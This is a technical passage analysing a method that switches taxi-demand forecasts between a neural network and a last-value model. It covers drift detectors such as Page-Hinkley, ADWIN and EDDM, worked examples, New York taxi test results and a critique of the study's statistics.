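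Some details the paper leaves unclear slightly change when the system switches models. If the average drops errors older than six hours, the system returns to the complex model after hour 11. If the rule averages squared errors, the system returns after hour 14. With a plain average of the last six errors, the two models are tied after hours 2 and 12, so both switches would depend on how ties are broken, which the paper doesn't specify.

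### The two delays

The system uses the complex model for the first two hours of the shift before it switches. In hour 1 both models fail, and the simple one is slightly worse, so the errors give no reason to prefer it. The first evidence for the simple model comes at the end of hour 2, so no rule that compares these errors could switch sooner.

A smaller shift takes longer to trigger a switch to the simple model, because the simple model first has to make up the complex model's normal lead of 60. If the complex model's error rose only to 200, and the simple model's was 250 in hour 1 and 110 in each hour after that, the switch would come after hour 3.

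The second delay comes when conditions return to normal. The system still uses the simple model in hour 9, which is unavoidable because the end of the shift could not be predicted from past errors. It keeps using the simple model for three more hours because the averages still contain the large errors from the shift. By hour 8 the simple model is ahead by 257, far more than the complex model's normal lead of 60, so this lead takes longer to undo. The delay does not keep growing with the length of the shift, because the simple model's lead can never exceed 290 in this example. Even after a shift of several days, the system would switch back to the complex model four hours after conditions returned to normal.

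These delays determine how long a shift must last for the switch to be worthwhile. The next table uses the same errors and changes only the length of the shift.

| Length of shift | Hours in which the simple model is used | Total error saved compared with the complex model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | none | 0 |
| 2 hours | 3 | −400 |
| 3 hours | 3–4 | −110 |
| 4 hours | 3–6 | 120 |
| 5 hours | 3–8 | 350 |
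| 8 hours | 3–12 | 1,160 |

The system gains from reacting to a shift only if the shift lasts at least four hours. The threshold is the same with squared errors. A one-hour disturbance does no harm because the system never switches. A two-hour disturbance is the worst case because the system switches to the simple model for the hour in which the latest count is out of date.

If the shift is permanent and the complex model cannot adapt to it, the system may keep using the simple model until somebody retrains the complex one. A long run of forecasts from the simple model is therefore a reason to check the complex model. Baier also suggests using the record of past switches to identify variables missing from the complex model.

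### Choosing the window length

Baier and colleagues do not explain why they chose six hours or report results for other windows. In the example, other windows would have the following effects, again with $\lambda = 2/(N+1)$.

| Window | Changes to the simple model after hour | Changes back after hour | Total error saved | One-hour lead needed for a switch in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 1,340 | more than 0 |
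| 3 hours | 2 | 9 | 1,340 | more than 60 |
| 6 hours | 2 | 12 | 1,160 | more than 150 |
| 12 hours | 3 | 15 | 690 | more than 330 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 17 | 280 | more than 690 |

The short windows look best here only because the example has no random noise. The last column shows how much more accurate the simple model has to be in a single hour to cause a switch when nothing has changed. With a one-hour window, the simple model only has to be more accurate by chance for one hour. If the complex model misses by 150 trips in one normal hour and the simple model by 20, one-hour and three-hour windows cause a switch, but a six-hour window does not. After a false switch, forecasts miss by about 60 more trips for each hour that the system uses the simple model.

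The daily pattern causes a problem that no choice of window fully solves. Just before the morning rush, a six-hour average contains mostly errors from the night, when demand may be flat, so the simple model may look more accurate than it will be during the rush. A 24-hour window covers the whole pattern but reacts slowly. The system could instead compare errors from the same hour on earlier days, but those errors would not reflect a storm that began this morning.

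### Adding a margin or a minimum stay

The rule of Baier and colleagues switches models whenever the other model's average error is lower, however small the difference. A designer could instead require that average to be lower by a margin of, say, 50 trips. In the example, the first switch then comes after hour 3 instead of hour 2, and the return comes after hour 17 instead of hour 12. The total saving falls from 1,160 to 570.

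A margin of 60 or more would keep the system on the simple model forever here, because the complex model's lead in normal times is only 60. It is safer to require the margin only for leaving the complex model. With a one-way margin of 50, the system returns to the complex model after hour 12, as before, and saves 870.

The one-way margin also prevents the harmful switch in a two-hour shift, but it increases the loss in a three-hour shift from 110 to 400, because the system now changes models after hour 3, just as the shift ends. A four-hour shift now also produces a small loss, so the shortest shift worth reacting to rises to five hours. Any added delay has a similar effect, because the worst shift is always the one that ends just as the system reacts.

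A minimum stay also reduces switching by requiring the system to keep each new model for a fixed number of hours. A six-hour minimum would not affect the eight-hour example, where the simple model stays in use for ten hours anyway. In the two-hour shift, it would prevent the system from correcting its mistake after one hour, and the loss would rise from 400 to 700.

A minimum stay prevents rapid switching between the models when their average errors are nearly equal. Such switching does little harm to the taxi forecasts themselves, since both forecasts are ready every hour and models with similar recent errors are about equally good choices. It causes more trouble if people plan around the forecasts, for instance if a dispatcher has to move drivers each time the forecast jumps.

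## Standard drift detectors used as switches

Baier and colleagues also tried using three well-known drift detectors, Page-Hinkley, ADWIN and EDDM, instead of their error comparison to decide when to switch models. Each detector monitored the errors of a single model, and at every alarm the system switched to whichever model was not in use. With all three detectors, the taxi forecasts were less accurate than those of the complex model alone. This is partly because the detectors can be slow on hourly data, and partly because an alarm doesn't indicate which model is better.

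### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test adds up the differences between each new error and the average error so far. Chance differences mostly cancel out, while a lasting rise in error makes the sum grow. The test belongs to a family of cumulative-sum methods that E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

Let $e_t$ be the latest error and $\bar{e}_t$ the mean of all errors up to and including it. The test calculates

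$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (e_t - \bar{e}_t - \delta), \qquad M_t = \min(S_1, \dots, S_t),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t - M_t > \lambda$. The tolerance $\delta$ makes the sum fall slowly in normal conditions, and $S_t - M_t$ measures how far it has risen since its lowest point. The threshold $\lambda$ governs the false-alarm rate, as *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes. The test stores only four numbers: the count of errors, their mean, the sum and its minimum.

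Here is the test on ten invented hourly errors in trips, with $\delta = 5$ and $\lambda = 200$. Conditions change in hour 7.

| Hour | Error | Mean so far | Error − mean − 5 | Sum | Lowest sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | 48 | −7 | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 54 | 50 | −1 | −13 | −13 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 53 | 4 | −9 | −13 | 4 |
| 5 | 48 | 52 | −9 | −18 | −18 | 0 |
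| 6 | 52 | 52 | −5 | −23 | −23 | 0 |
| 7 | 150 | 66 | 79 | 56 | −23 | 79 |
| 8 | 146 | 76 | 65 | 121 | −23 | 144 |
| 9 | 148 | 84 | 59 | 180 | −23 | 203 |
| 10 | 154 | 91 | 58 | 238 | −23 | 261 |

The alarm comes after hour 9, the third bad hour. It would have come an hour earlier with a threshold of 100 and an hour later with a threshold of 250.

Each bad hour adds less than the one before because the mean is rising too. After a long normal period, the mean would hardly move, and an increase of $d$ in the error would add about $d - \delta$ per hour. The alarm would then take about $\lambda/(d-\delta)$ hours, which is three hours for an increase of 100 trips and 14 for an increase of 20. An increase of 5 trips or less stays within the tolerance, so only chance could cause an alarm.

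The test also misses changes that end before the sum reaches the threshold and changes that don't affect the mean error. The form given here detects only increases, so it can't signal a switch back to the complex model when a storm ends and that model's error falls. A two-sided version keeps a second sum to detect decreases.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, a detector that sets its own window length. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and, after each new value, checks the ways to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a bound, ADWIN drops old values, and software that uses it as a detector treats this as an alarm. The window keeps growing in stable periods.

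The input values must lie between 0 and 1. For parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$ values in a window of $n$, the bound is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà prove two things about it. If the true mean has not changed within the window, the probability of a cut at any one step is at most $\alpha$. If the true means of two parts differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

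Both guarantees assume that the values are independent, which hourly forecast errors usually aren't. The first also applies to each step separately. With $\alpha = 0.002$, it would allow up to 114 false alarms on average over the 56,951 hours of the taxi test, although the bound is conservative and the real number should be much lower.

The same caution makes ADWIN slow. In the eight-hour shift from the earlier example, the complex model's error rises from 50 trips to 400, or from 0.1 to 0.8 after dividing by 500. With 100 normal hours in the window and $\alpha = 0.002$, the difference of 0.7 would first exceed the bound after 15 hours, so ADWIN misses the shift. With 1,000 normal hours, it would take 16 hours. A common variant that accounts for the window's variance is no faster in this example.

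Software can add to the delay. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox*, the Python library River runs ADWIN's test only every 32 steps by default. The gap between tests may be a fraction of a second for a stream of sensor readings, but it is 32 hours for hourly taxi counts.

The basic ADWIN algorithm stores the whole window, while ADWIN2 saves memory by storing summaries of blocks of values. The user chooses only $\alpha$. ADWIN detects both increases and decreases in the mean, but like Page-Hinkley it misses changes that leave the mean unchanged. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes an alternative, KSWIN, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of errors in an older window and a recent one. With enough data, KSWIN would detect a change from errors of 10, 10, 10 and 10 trips to errors of 0, 0, 0 and 40, even though the mean stays at 10.

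### EDDM

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, monitors the distance between a classifier's consecutive errors, which shrinks as the classifier gets worse. If a classifier is wrong on its 20th, 45th and 60th examples, the distances are 25 and 15. According to the documentation for scikit-multiflow's Python implementation, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, the method is meant to detect gradual drift better than the older Drift Detection Method while also performing well on sudden drift.

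After each mistake, EDDM updates the mean distance $p$ and its standard deviation $s$. It also stores the values $p_{\max}$ and $s_{\max}$ from the point at which $p + 2s$ was largest. The test uses the ratio

$$r = \frac{p + 2s}{p_{\max} + 2s_{\max}}.$$

A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning, and one below 0.90 triggers an alarm. The warning is meant for systems that retrain, and it has no obvious use in a switch between two finished models. datadriftR's *EDDM* lists a setting for the minimum number of mistakes before detection starts, normally 30.

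EDDM does not signal drift when a model improves, because longer distances between errors only raise the stored maximum. That maximum does not fall until the detector restarts, so an unusually good stretch can make ordinary performance look like drift later.

### Converting numerical errors

Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, describes EDDM as a method for binary classifiers. To apply it to taxi forecasts, which are hardly ever exactly right, the user has to pick a cutoff above which an error counts as a mistake. Wang (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, considers EDDM ill-suited to numerical prediction because this cutoff is artificial. With a cutoff of 100 trips, EDDM misses a rise in the error from 50 to 95 or from 110 to 400. Baier and colleagues had to make such a conversion to use EDDM but do not say how.

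Even a sensible cutoff can leave EDDM too slow. Suppose that 5% of normal hours count as mistakes, independently of each other, and that every hour counts as a mistake during a storm. EDDM needs about 25 days to collect its first 30 mistakes. If the storm comes right after that, and the averages match their expected values, the ratio falls below 0.90 after about 10 hours. If the storm comes after 300 mistakes, the ratio takes about 95 hours to fall that far, because the new, shorter distances between mistakes have to outweigh a longer history.

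ADWIN's guarantee applies only to values between 0 and 1, but scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN* accepts any numeric value. If errors are measured in trips and the bound is 0.7, a change of a single trip in the mean would count as drift. The user therefore has to divide the errors by a maximum and cap anything above it. In the storm example, dividing by 1,000 instead of 500 halves the jump, and the alarm then takes more than four days instead of 15 hours. A low maximum gives faster alarms, but the cap hides any further increase in error.

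Page-Hinkley works with errors of any size. However, its tolerance and threshold are in the units of the errors, so settings that suit a busy zone may never produce an alarm in a quiet one. Wang criticises its reliance on hand-tuned thresholds.

The user also chooses which error to feed the detector. Squared errors suit a system judged by RMSE, and they would let Page-Hinkley and ADWIN detect the change in the KSWIN example, where the mean squared error rises from 100 to 400. But they also give a single extreme hour even more influence. *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications* (Trat, 2026) describes feeding a detector the mean squared error of a batch of forecasts, which reduces the noise. Each hour's forecasts for the 20 taxi zones form a natural batch.

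Errors are usually larger during rush hour than at night, so a detector may flag the normal morning increase as drift. Dividing each error by the typical error for that hour of the week would remove most of this pattern.

### Reliability in recent tests

Trat finds that research on drift detection for numerical prediction is still at an early stage, with few benchmark data sets and few studies that feed forecast errors to detectors. In one of the most direct tests, *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) used a neural network to forecast the load on computers in Alibaba's data centres and made a small update to the network at every alarm. They injected four kinds of drift into each of two data sets, in streams of 301 steps. ADWIN and the Drift Detection Method never raised an alarm. Page-Hinkley raised one in each stream of the first data set and zero to five in each stream of the second.

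On the first data set, the injected sudden shift was too small for ADWIN to detect in so few steps, whatever kind of errors it received. The shift raised the network's average error only from 0.165 to 0.178. On the rescaled values that ADWIN received, that is a rise of about 0.08 in the second half of the stream. ADWIN's bound for two halves of 150 values is 0.26 with the $\alpha$ of 0.05 that Miao and colleagues used. The size of the shift is a simpler explanation for this result than theirs, which is that these detectors were designed for classification errors.

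The missing alarm on the second data set is harder to explain. The same shift quadrupled the average error, from 0.031 to 0.129. If the extra error was spread evenly over the second half, the formula predicts an alarm after about 22 steps. Either most of the increase came from a few extreme steps and was hidden by the cap on the inputs, or something in the set-up prevented the alarm.

Miao and colleagues propose their own detector, which raises an alarm when the mean of recent errors exceeds the model's mean error on held-out data. Early versions used the mean error on the training data instead and never raised an alarm. The final version raised 42 alarms on the first data set with the sudden shift, but also 35 on the same data without any injected drift. Such extra alarms do little harm when each leads to one small update, but they would make a system that changes models at every alarm unusable.

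Two recent benchmarks of drift detectors disagree. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranks ADWIN among the fastest detectors and the best at finding true drifts, though prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and the Drift Detection Method are slower but raise fewer false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tested classifiers on artificial streams at default software settings and found nearly the opposite. The Drift Detection Method had a false-alarm rate of 0.65, compared with 0.18 for ADWIN and 0.13 for Page-Hinkley, and ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in SEA, a standard artificial stream.

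*What Changed?* also looked for settings that produced no false alarms on unchanging data. No setting in the tested range achieved this for EDDM or the Drift Detection Method. Page-Hinkley achieved it only with a threshold so high that it missed every SEA drift.

At the default settings, Page-Hinkley detected drifts after 90 to 690 observations, which would be about four days to four weeks of hourly data. The comparison is a little unfair, since a large numerical error carries more information than one wrong classification. But a detector this slow is of no use for a storm that lasts a day.

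### From alarm to action

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises research on drift detection for focusing on whether a change occurred and not on what to do about it. Researchers usually assume that an alarm leads to retraining, and they judge detectors by their delays and false alarms, not by how useful the response is. A false alarm can do more harm when it triggers a change of models, because a good forecast may be replaced with a bad one, than when it triggers retraining, which mainly wastes computing time.

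An alarm means only that one stream of errors has changed. Baier and colleagues suspect that the detectors did poorly in their test because they track one model's errors, while the error intersection approach uses the errors of both. A detector that monitors only the complex model's errors cannot show whether the simple model is better. It also raises no alarm if the complex model's error stays the same while the simple model's falls below it. Even for a single model, an unchanged error rate does not rule out drift, as *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) shows for classifiers.

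Switching models at every alarm, or toggling, can turn one missed alarm into a series of wrong choices. If the detector misses the end of a storm, the simple model stays in use during the calm that follows. When the next storm begins, a correct alarm brings back the complex model just as it starts to fail. Every correct alarm after that also selects the wrong model, until the detector makes a second mistake that reverses the effect of the first.

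Suppose the detector misses each change with probability $q$, independently, and never raises a false alarm. After $N$ changes, the probability that the wrong model is in use is

$$\frac{1-(1-2q)^N}{2}.$$

With $q = 5\%$, this probability reaches 44% after ten storms (20 changes), which is hardly better than choosing a model by coin toss. False alarms have the same effect.

In the worked example, a mistake that leaves the simple model in use for 30 quiet days adds 60 trips of error an hour, or 43,200 in total. The error comparison would have to handle 37 distribution shifts of eight hours each to reduce error by as much.

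It also matters which model's errors the detector receives. If it always receives the complex model's errors, a one-sided Page-Hinkley test will not detect the end of the storm. If it receives the errors of whichever model is in use, switching models changes the error stream. In the example, the error drops from 400 to 110 when the simple model takes over, and a two-sided detector may raise an alarm and switch back to the complex model during the storm. Restarting the detector at each switch avoids this, but the detector then needs time to build a new reference. Baier and colleagues say that Page-Hinkley analysed the errors of "either" model, but they do not specify which or report any detector's settings.

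### Better ways to use an alarm

The simplest remedy is to use the simple model for a fixed period after an alarm, say 12 hours, and then return to the complex model automatically. This limits the damage a mistake can do. The right period depends on how long disturbances usually last, and a three-day storm would need repeated alarms.

A second option is to run the detector on the complex model's error minus the simple model's, $d_t = e^c_t - e^s_t$. The system should compare this difference with zero, not with its own past mean. Otherwise a rise from −60 to −20 could trigger an alarm even though the complex model is still ahead. While the complex model is in use, the system calculates

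$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + d_t - \delta)$$

and changes to the simple model when $G_t > \lambda$. While the simple model is in use, it applies the same formula to $-d_t$, starting again from zero. The sign of the difference determines which model to use, so one mistake does not reverse the decisions that follow.

The third option is to use the alarm only to start a comparison between the models. When no comparison is running, the system uses the complex model, even if the simple one had the smaller error in the latest hour. After an alarm, it uses whichever model had the smaller error in the latest hour, or over the latest two or three hours if the errors are noisy. The comparison ends once the complex model has had the smaller error for, say, six hours in a row. DriftSurf, a method for classification, also follows an alarm with a trial period.

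The table shows how much error, in trips, each of these rules saves on the earlier worked example compared with using the complex model alone. All rules use $\delta = 5$ and $\lambda = 200$. Where a rule needs a separate alarm, we use a two-sided Page-Hinkley test on the complex model's errors. The test has a long normal history and restarts after each alarm.

| Rule | Eight-hour shift | One-hour disturbance | False alarm in a quiet period |
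|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle at every alarm | 1,630 | −400, then −60 an hour until the next alarm | −60 an hour until the next alarm |
| Return after 12 hours | 1,390 | −1,060 | −720 |
| Detector on the difference | 1,340 | 0 | −240 |
| Alarm, then hourly comparison | 1,340 | 0 | 0 |
| Error intersection, six-hour average | 1,160 | 0 | does not use alarms |

Toggling performs best in the eight-hour shift because both alarms arrive promptly. The first comes after one bad hour, before there is any evidence that the simple model will do better. Switching this early makes toggling perform badly in the one-hour disturbance. The system changes models just as conditions return to normal, and the restarted detector can't detect that the disturbance has ended because it has no record of it.

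The detector on the difference and the comparison after an alarm both wait for that evidence, so they switch to the simple model one hour later. They return to the complex model after hour 9, three hours earlier than the error intersection approach, because they don't use a six-hour average. With either method, a two-hour shift, the worst case for the original rule, still results in a loss of 400 trips.

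These figures contain no random noise, which favours rules that react to a single hour. Comparing the models only after an alarm gives some protection against noise, because chance differences between them have no effect before then. But the comparison depends on the detector. ADWIN needs 15 hours to raise an alarm in this example, so the comparison would never start and the system would use the complex model throughout the shift.

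## The New York taxi-demand test

Baier and colleagues tested the error intersection approach (EIA) on six and a half years of hourly taxi demand in New York. It reduced the complex model's RMSE from 50.478 to 50.370 trips, a gain of about 0.2%. In the few hours when the system used the simple model, the gain was 8.4%.

### The data and the set-up

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission publishes a record of every taxi trip in the city. Baier and colleagues used about 1.4 billion yellow-cab trips from January 2009 to June 2018. They left out other services, such as Uber, because only the yellow-cab records cover the whole period.

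Hofmann describes the same experiment in more detail in his thesis. He removed implausible records, such as trips with a negative fare or a distance of zero, and counted the pick-ups in each taxi zone and hour. When the clocks go back in November, the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 happens twice, and he split its trips evenly between the two.

The test covers only the 20 busiest of the city's 263 zones, and these 20 account for almost 60% of demand. Nineteen of them are in Manhattan and the other is LaGuardia Airport. In 2012 they averaged 573 trips per hour per zone.

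Testing began in 2012. The complex model was retrained each year on the previous three years of data, so its 2013 forecasts came from a network trained on 2010–2012. Over the test period, yellow-cab trips fell from 173.8 million in 2012 to 111.7 million in 2017.

Besides the RMSE, they report the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides the size of each error by the sum of the forecast and the true count, then averages the results. A forecast of 90 trips for a true count of 110 gives 20/200, or 10%.

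The second measure, sMAPE, is useful because falling demand can lower the RMSE even when predictions don't improve. Hofmann also tested a network that he trained once and never updated. It became less accurate between 2012 and 2018, with its sMAPE rising from 5.46% to 8.57%, but its RMSE fell from 54.54 to 52.90 because there were fewer trips.

### The results

| Method | RMSE | sMAPE | Switches |
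|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 115.871 | 13.80% | – |
| Complex model alone | 50.478 | 6.01% | – |
| Weighted average of both models | 58.381 | 6.75% | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 82.176 | 9.79% | 1,811 |
| ADWIN | 97.657 | 11.64% | 70 |
| EDDM | 112.783 | 13.47% | 30 |
| Three-hour rule | 50.391 | 5.99% | 397 |
| EIA | 50.370 | 5.98% | 365 |

The three-hour rule, which appears only in Hofmann's thesis, uses the simple model only if that model was more accurate in each of the last three hours. Its results do not differ significantly from EIA's, so exactly how the models are compared seems to matter little on this data.

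The weighted average weights each model according to the other model's share of recent errors. At the long-run error levels in the table, the simple model would get a weight of about 30%. That makes the forecast worse in ordinary hours, when the simple model's errors are more than twice as large as the other model's.

EIA used the simple model in 706 of 56,951 hours (1.24%). In all other hours, its forecasts were identical to the complex model's. Over the 706 hours, its RMSE was 75.31, compared with 82.21 for the complex model.

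The complex model's RMSE in the 706 hours was only 63% above its long-run level, whereas the shift in the worked example multiplied the complex model's error by eight. The network receives the last 24 hours of demand, so it probably adapted somewhat. The simple model's RMSE was well below its long-run level of 116. A likely reason is that many of these hours fell in storms or on holidays, when demand is low and changes less from hour to hour.

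The published numbers do not quite fit together. Since the two methods differ only in the 706 hours, EIA's overall RMSE should be

$$\sqrt{50.478^2 - \frac{706}{56{,}951}\left(82.21^2 - 75.31^2\right)} \approx 50.34,$$

not 50.370. If Baier and colleagues calculated an RMSE for each hour and then averaged these, the result should be 50.39. Hofmann's thesis has a similar discrepancy. It gives the network's RMSE for 2012 as 60.98 in one chapter and 54.54 in another, with the same sMAPE both times, perhaps because he averaged over zones or hours in different ways. Differences of this kind do not affect the ranking of the detectors, but even the smaller ones are not negligible next to a gain of 0.108 trips.

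### How long the detectors used the simple model

With each of the three detectors, the system did worse than the complex model alone. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the number of hours that each detector left the simple model in use, but the errors allow an estimate. Suppose that each model's squared error was typical in every hour. The share of time on the simple model is then

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}^2 - 50.478^2}{115.871^2 - 50.478^2}.$$

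The sMAPE allows a similar estimate, without the squares.

| Detector | Estimated time on the simple model, from RMSE | Estimated time on the simple model, from sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 39% | 49% |
| ADWIN | 64% | 72% |
| EDDM | 94% | 96% |

The estimates in both columns are rough, because a detector may have selected the simple model in hours that were unusually easy or hard to predict. But even the lowest estimate is about 30 times the share under EIA.

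Hofmann's set-up helps explain this. He used the detectors from scikit-multiflow, and their only input was whether each forecast was right or wrong. A forecast counted as right if it was within 20% of the true count, or if both numbers were 100 or less. The detector monitored whichever model was in use and restarted after each alarm.

Hofmann found that alarms were much rarer while the simple model was in use, and he attributes this to its steadier error. An sMAPE of 13.8% corresponds to a typical miss of a quarter to a third of the true count, so many of the simple model's forecasts must have counted as wrong. But a restarted detector has no record of the complex model's better performance, so a high rate of mistakes does not trigger an alarm if it stays steady.

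### The blizzard of January 2015

EIA worked as intended during the blizzard. It switched to the simple model at about 16:00 on Monday 26 January and used it for 20 hours of the following day. Baier and colleagues single out a peak at around 5:00 as a clear failure of the complex model. EIA's RMSE for 27 January was 13.94% lower than the complex model's.

The larger blizzard of January 2016 left a record 70 cm of snow. EIA reduced the RMSE by 37.52% on 23 January and by 20.20% on the 24th, when it used the simple model all day. On the 25th it used the simple model for another 11 hours, and its RMSE was 1.44% higher than the complex model's, possibly because EIA was slow to return to the complex model after conditions improved.

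### Storms and holidays

Hofmann lists the 22 days on which EIA used the simple model most. These days account for half of the 706 hours. EIA was more accurate than the complex model on 14 of them and less accurate on eight.

| Type of day | Days | Days on which EIA was more accurate | Best and worst change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 10 | 8 | −48.46% and +21.59% |
| Fourth of July | 4 | 3 | −23.43% and +2.74% |
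| Christmas Day | 6 | 1 | −5.66% and +16.28% |
| 1 January 2013 and 26 December 2016 | 2 | 2 | −7.75% and −0.76% |

The approach therefore improved forecasts in most storms but usually made them worse at Christmas. This may be because a holiday, unlike a severe storm, leaves much of the daily pattern intact, which puts the last-value forecast at a disadvantage.

The paper lists only six such days, all improvements, and leaves out the losses. Baier and colleagues could not identify a cause for two of the six, 1 August 2013 and 25 June 2017. They see it as a strength that the approach can react to a disturbance without any information about its cause.

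The gain is also concentrated in very few days. On 29 October 2012, during Hurricane Sandy, EIA reduced the RMSE by 24.41 trips according to the paper and by 31.72% according to the thesis, which together imply an RMSE of about 77 for the complex model and 53 for EIA. The same calculation is possible for Christmas Day 2012 and for a storm on 21 March 2018. If both works describe the same forecasts, these three days account for roughly 40% to 50% of the total reduction in squared error over six and a half years. The overall gain could have been much smaller if a few winters had been mild.

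Outside the 22 days, most uses of the simple model were brief. If the system started with the complex model, the 365 switches produced 183 periods on the simple model. If each of the 22 days accounts for one or two of these, 140 to 160 periods remain for the other 353 hours, averaging a little over two hours each. In the worked example, periods of one or two hours on the simple model made the forecasts worse, so many of the real switches may not have helped either.

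### The Diebold-Mariano test

An improvement of 0.108 trips could be an accident of the particular years in the test. To check this, Baier and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard way to compare the accuracy of two forecasts. For each forecast it takes the difference between the two squared errors,

$$d_i = (e_i^{\text{complex}})^2 - (e_i^{\text{EIA}})^2,$$

which is positive when EIA was more accurate. The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero on average. The test statistic divides the observed average by an estimate of its standard error:

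$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of differences, $\gamma_0$ is their variance and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Baier and colleagues report a p-value of $1.89 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 5.2. At face value, this means two equally accurate methods would almost never differ this much by chance. The p-value measures only the strength of the evidence for a difference, so the gain could still be very small.

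The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the forecasts are not independent. During a storm, the simple model may be more accurate for 20 hours in a row, and those hours are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. The covariance terms account for this dependence if $h$ is large enough. Hofmann considers $h = n^{1/3}+1$ generally sufficient. For a single hourly series, that is about 39 hours, which is longer than most storms.

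The zones are also related, since a blizzard hits all 20 at once. Averaging the differences across zones before the test would account for this. But Baier and colleagues cite their more than 1.13 million predictions when they introduce the test, so they may have entered every zone's forecasts separately. If so, $h$ is about 105, and the result depends on how the forecasts are ordered. If they are ordered by hour, 105 steps cover only about five hours, which is much shorter than a storm. If they are ordered by zone, the formula treats the zones as nearly independent.

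The second problem could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. If the differences in any two zones have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average difference across zones is $1+19r$ times what it would be for independent zones. With $r = 0.2$, the statistic falls from 5.2 to 2.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.02. With $r = 0.5$, the statistic falls to 1.6 and the p-value rises to about 0.11. Neither work reports the actual correlation.

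The test also assumes that the differences have stable statistical properties over time. In this data, they are exactly zero in almost 99% of hours and occasionally very large, and demand falls by more than a third. The normal distribution may be a poor approximation here.

The p-value may also belong to a different comparison. In Hofmann's thesis, the same $1.89 \times 10^{-7}$ is the result for the three-hour rule against the complex model, not for EIA. Two comparisons are unlikely to give p-values that agree to three digits, so one attribution is probably wrong. The two rules performed almost equally well, so the correct value for EIA may be similar.

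Hofmann also ran the test separately for each zone. EIA reduced the RMSE in 13 of the 20 zones, and the reduction was significant in nine. In Upper East Side South, the busiest zone, it made the forecasts significantly worse, though only by 0.13 trips. Separate tests avoid the problem of combining the zones, but the same storms affected all of them, so the nine significant results are much weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

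### Why EIA did better than the detectors

Baier and colleagues attribute EIA's advantage to the extra information in the second model's errors. The three-hour rule also compares both models, and its good result supports this explanation.

But the detectors and EIA differed in more than the amount of information they used. The detectors also had to work with toggling, and they received only right-or-wrong information, while EIA used the full size of the errors.

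A second study of the same taxi data suggests that the detectors were not the main problem. *Switching Scheme* (Baier, Kellner and colleagues, 2020) used alarms to update a model instead of replacing it. Its main model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an RMSE of 57.568 without updates and 54.447 with an update at each of ADWIN's 28 alarms. The other three detectors also improved the forecasts. A fixed schedule of one update per quarter did equally well, at 54.430, so the timing of ADWIN's alarms did not improve RMSE further. But the alarms did no harm, whereas in the switching test they almost doubled the complex model's error. The two tests are not directly comparable, however, because *Switching Scheme* deals with slow drift and counted a forecast as right only if it was within 10% of the true count.

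Poor detector settings may also have contributed. Hofmann describes how he connected the detectors but not which thresholds he used. Page-Hinkley changed models about once every 31 hours for six and a half years, far more often than storms and holidays could explain. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of switches, though not necessarily the time spent on the wrong model. ADWIN and EDDM changed models much less often and produced worse forecasts.

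### Whether a better complex model would remove the benefit

The fallback helps only when the complex model performs badly, so it might help little if the complex model were stronger. Baier and colleagues expected their small network to be less accurate than more elaborate neural networks, and they had not tried XGBoost.

*Switching Scheme* fills part of this gap by comparing several models, all trained once on data from 2009 and 2010 and tested on the following years.

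| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 57.568 |
| Small neural network, as in the EIA test | 58.015 |
| LSTM, a network designed for sequences | 64.047 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 91.621 |
| Last-value forecast | 132.045 |

The small network was within 1% of XGBoost and clearly better than the LSTM, although Baier and colleagues suspect the LSTM needed more than two years of training data. So a more sophisticated method would not necessarily have made the complex model much better on average. The comparison does not show how these models behave during storms, when a fallback would be useful.

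The retraining schedule made a larger difference than the switch did. Hofmann's results for the complex model alone are as follows.

| Retraining | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Never | 54.38 |
| Once a year | 50.48 |
| Twice a year | 50.17 |
| Four times a year | 50.92 |

Yearly retraining reduced the RMSE by 3.90 trips, 36 times as much as adding EIA. Retraining twice a year without a fallback gave a lower RMSE than EIA with yearly retraining. Retraining four times a year was worse than retraining once, so some of the variation between schedules may be chance. Retraining also does not protect against storms. After 2012, there was only one month when the network retrained yearly was less accurate than the one Hofmann never retrained: January 2016, which had the record snowfall. The two methods address different kinds of drift, and a company could use both.

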